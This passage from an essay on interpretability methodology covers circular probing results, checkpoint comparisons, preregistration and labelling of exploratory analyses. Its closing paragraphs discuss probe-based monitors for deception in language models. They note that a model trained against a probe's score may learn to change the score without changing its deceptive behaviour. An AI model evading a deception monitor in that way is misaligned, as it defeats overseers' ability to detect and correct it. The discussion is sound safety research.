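Researchers who call a concept like emotion "emergent" should state whether the training data contained explicit labels ("this review is negative"), everyday uses of the relevant words, or only situations in which the concept would help predict what comes next.

When the training data is secret, Merullo and colleagues use a regression model to estimate how often it contained a term, based on measurements of the linear representation. The regression worked on a language model with different training data. A researcher can't cite the estimate as independent evidence that frequent mentions produced the representation, because the estimate came from the representation.

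### Models that are too expensive to retrain

Almost no one can retrain a frontier model to test one probing result. Other comparisons take fewer resources, but each supports a weaker claim than retraining would.

If a label entered at a late stage of training, researchers need to repeat only that stage. They can train two copies of the checkpoint from just before it, one with the label and one without. Macar and colleagues did this when they repeated OLMo's preference training to study reports of injected thoughts. In their integrated training, Szablewski and colleagues added a quirk to the original preference data. Researchers could instead remove a concept from that data.

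Researchers can compare existing checkpoints from before and after the label was added without training a new model. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra recommends routinely examining several checkpoints and notes that the MultiBERTs, Pythia and Mistral model families provide them. A feature of the finished network may be left over from an early stage of training and no longer do anything. Saphra also points out that observing training is not an experiment. If nearness becomes readable after the team adds $L_{\text{near}}$, the robot's additional steering practice could explain the change. Ruling that out requires a copy trained for the same time without the label.

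A checkpoint comparison also depends on whether the researcher fits a new probe at every checkpoint or reuses an old one. Fitting a new probe tests whether the concept is decodable at that checkpoint, while reusing an old one tests whether the concept still lies along the same direction. The choice can change the result. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk found that what a fitted probe could recover sometimes developed differently from what their fixed random directions revealed.

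The choice of layer and other settings can also favor the model used to choose them. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* compares seven pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 with the released base model, always injecting the disturbance at the same layer and strength. This keeps the checkpoints comparable, but the researchers had chosen the layer and strength that made the released model's answers most accurate. Earlier checkpoints might have done better with a different layer or strength.

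Small replicas are the remaining option, but a negative result from one is hard to interpret. OLMo-1B needed about four times as many mentions of a fact as OLMo-7B before a good linear representation appeared. Merullo and colleagues had only three models, so they could not attribute the difference to size. If size was the reason, a concept could be missing from a small replica and still emerge in a large model trained on the same text. A positive result is more useful because it shows that the label isn't necessary at the smaller size.

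Open training data lets researchers check the supervision list themselves. Merullo and colleagues searched roughly two trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms in about a day, using 900 processors. But such a search can miss passages that teach a model about dishonesty without using any word on the list.

### Separating the data and fixing the analysis

For the robot, the researcher might fit probes on sixty drives through the building, choose a layer on twenty more and test on a final twenty, all of them new to the network. The researcher also needs to choose the best layer for each network separately, using the same rule. Probes might detect nearness most accurately at layer 12 in the network trained with the auxiliary loss, but at layer 7 in the one trained on steering alone. Using layer 12 for both could then account for part of the 25-point gap.

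Preregistration fixes such choices in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the reforms that followed the replication crisis in psychology, along with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. Preregistration is harder to do convincingly with neural networks than with human participants, because a researcher can run an experiment in minutes and register it afterwards. A few interpretability researchers have started preregistering anyway and have found ways around this problem.

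One design is to test a prediction on networks trained after it was made. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* requires researchers to register a prediction before generating the test data. In a trial on small recurrent networks, a registered test identified the mechanism in 300 newly trained networks with an AUROC of 0.97. Thirteen of fifteen candidate hypotheses failed to reach their registered thresholds. Without those thresholds, researchers might have published some of the thirteen as promising trends.

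*Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether language models represent a choice before making it. The study used a locked test set and required its probe to beat all four baselines. For each of 293 pairs of situations, the probe had to pick the correct one of six candidates in both situations. It succeeded on 2.0% of pairs, below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used the text and the observed choice reached 19.5%. The probe beat one baseline, which got no pairs right. A less strict plan would have allowed the study to report only that comparison, but the published result was that the hypothesis was not met.

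Researchers can follow up an unexpected finding with a preregistered test on new data. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied tests in which a language model judges whether marked words fit a description of a feature. After looking at the data, Chen found that a rule that ignored the description and just counted the marks scored 0.905, where guessing scores 0.5. Chen then preregistered a test of the unchanged rule on 500 new features. The rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844, so the finding held up. On a small sample from another model, the comparison was inconclusive.

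These studies don't show how common preregistration is in interpretability, and preregistration can't fix a poor comparison. A team could preregister the prediction that a probe will find nearness in a network trained with $L_{\text{near}}$, and that prediction would always come true.

### Marking what remains circular

Some results will stay exploratory or circular even with these designs, but researchers can still publish them if they label them. Chen puts a dagger beside every analysis chosen after seeing the data. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of whether models compute intermediate values, lists each analysis in a table as preregistered, exploratory, pilot, or post hoc with a rule for interpreting the result written in advance. For one preregistered analysis, the table notes that part of the relevant data was already known. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), on similarities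 between the representations of different networks, presents exploratory and post hoc analyses as descriptions and uses the word "test" only for predictions frozen before scoring.

These labels record when a researcher made a choice. Circularity that comes from the training objective needs a different label, placed beside the score so that readers who look only at the score also see that training supervised the concept. For the robot, the result could be reported as "96% accuracy; training included near/far labels, so a high score was expected."

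A team that wants a monitor, such as an alarm that sounds whenever the robot is near its dock, doesn't need to avoid supervising the concept. The team only has to detect the concept, and an auxiliary loss helps by ensuring that the network represents it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a "dual benefit" from their position loss, which improved both the agents' performance and the readability of their activations. Developers could likewise train a language model so that known kinds of deception are easy to read from its activations.

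The guarantee covers only cases like the labelled ones, and developers may have no examples of the kind of deception that worries them most. If the team leaves one kind of deception out of the labels and the monitor still catches it, that is some evidence that the monitor will generalise. But once developers use a probe's score as a training signal, the score is no longer independent evidence, because the model may have learned to change the score without changing its behaviour.
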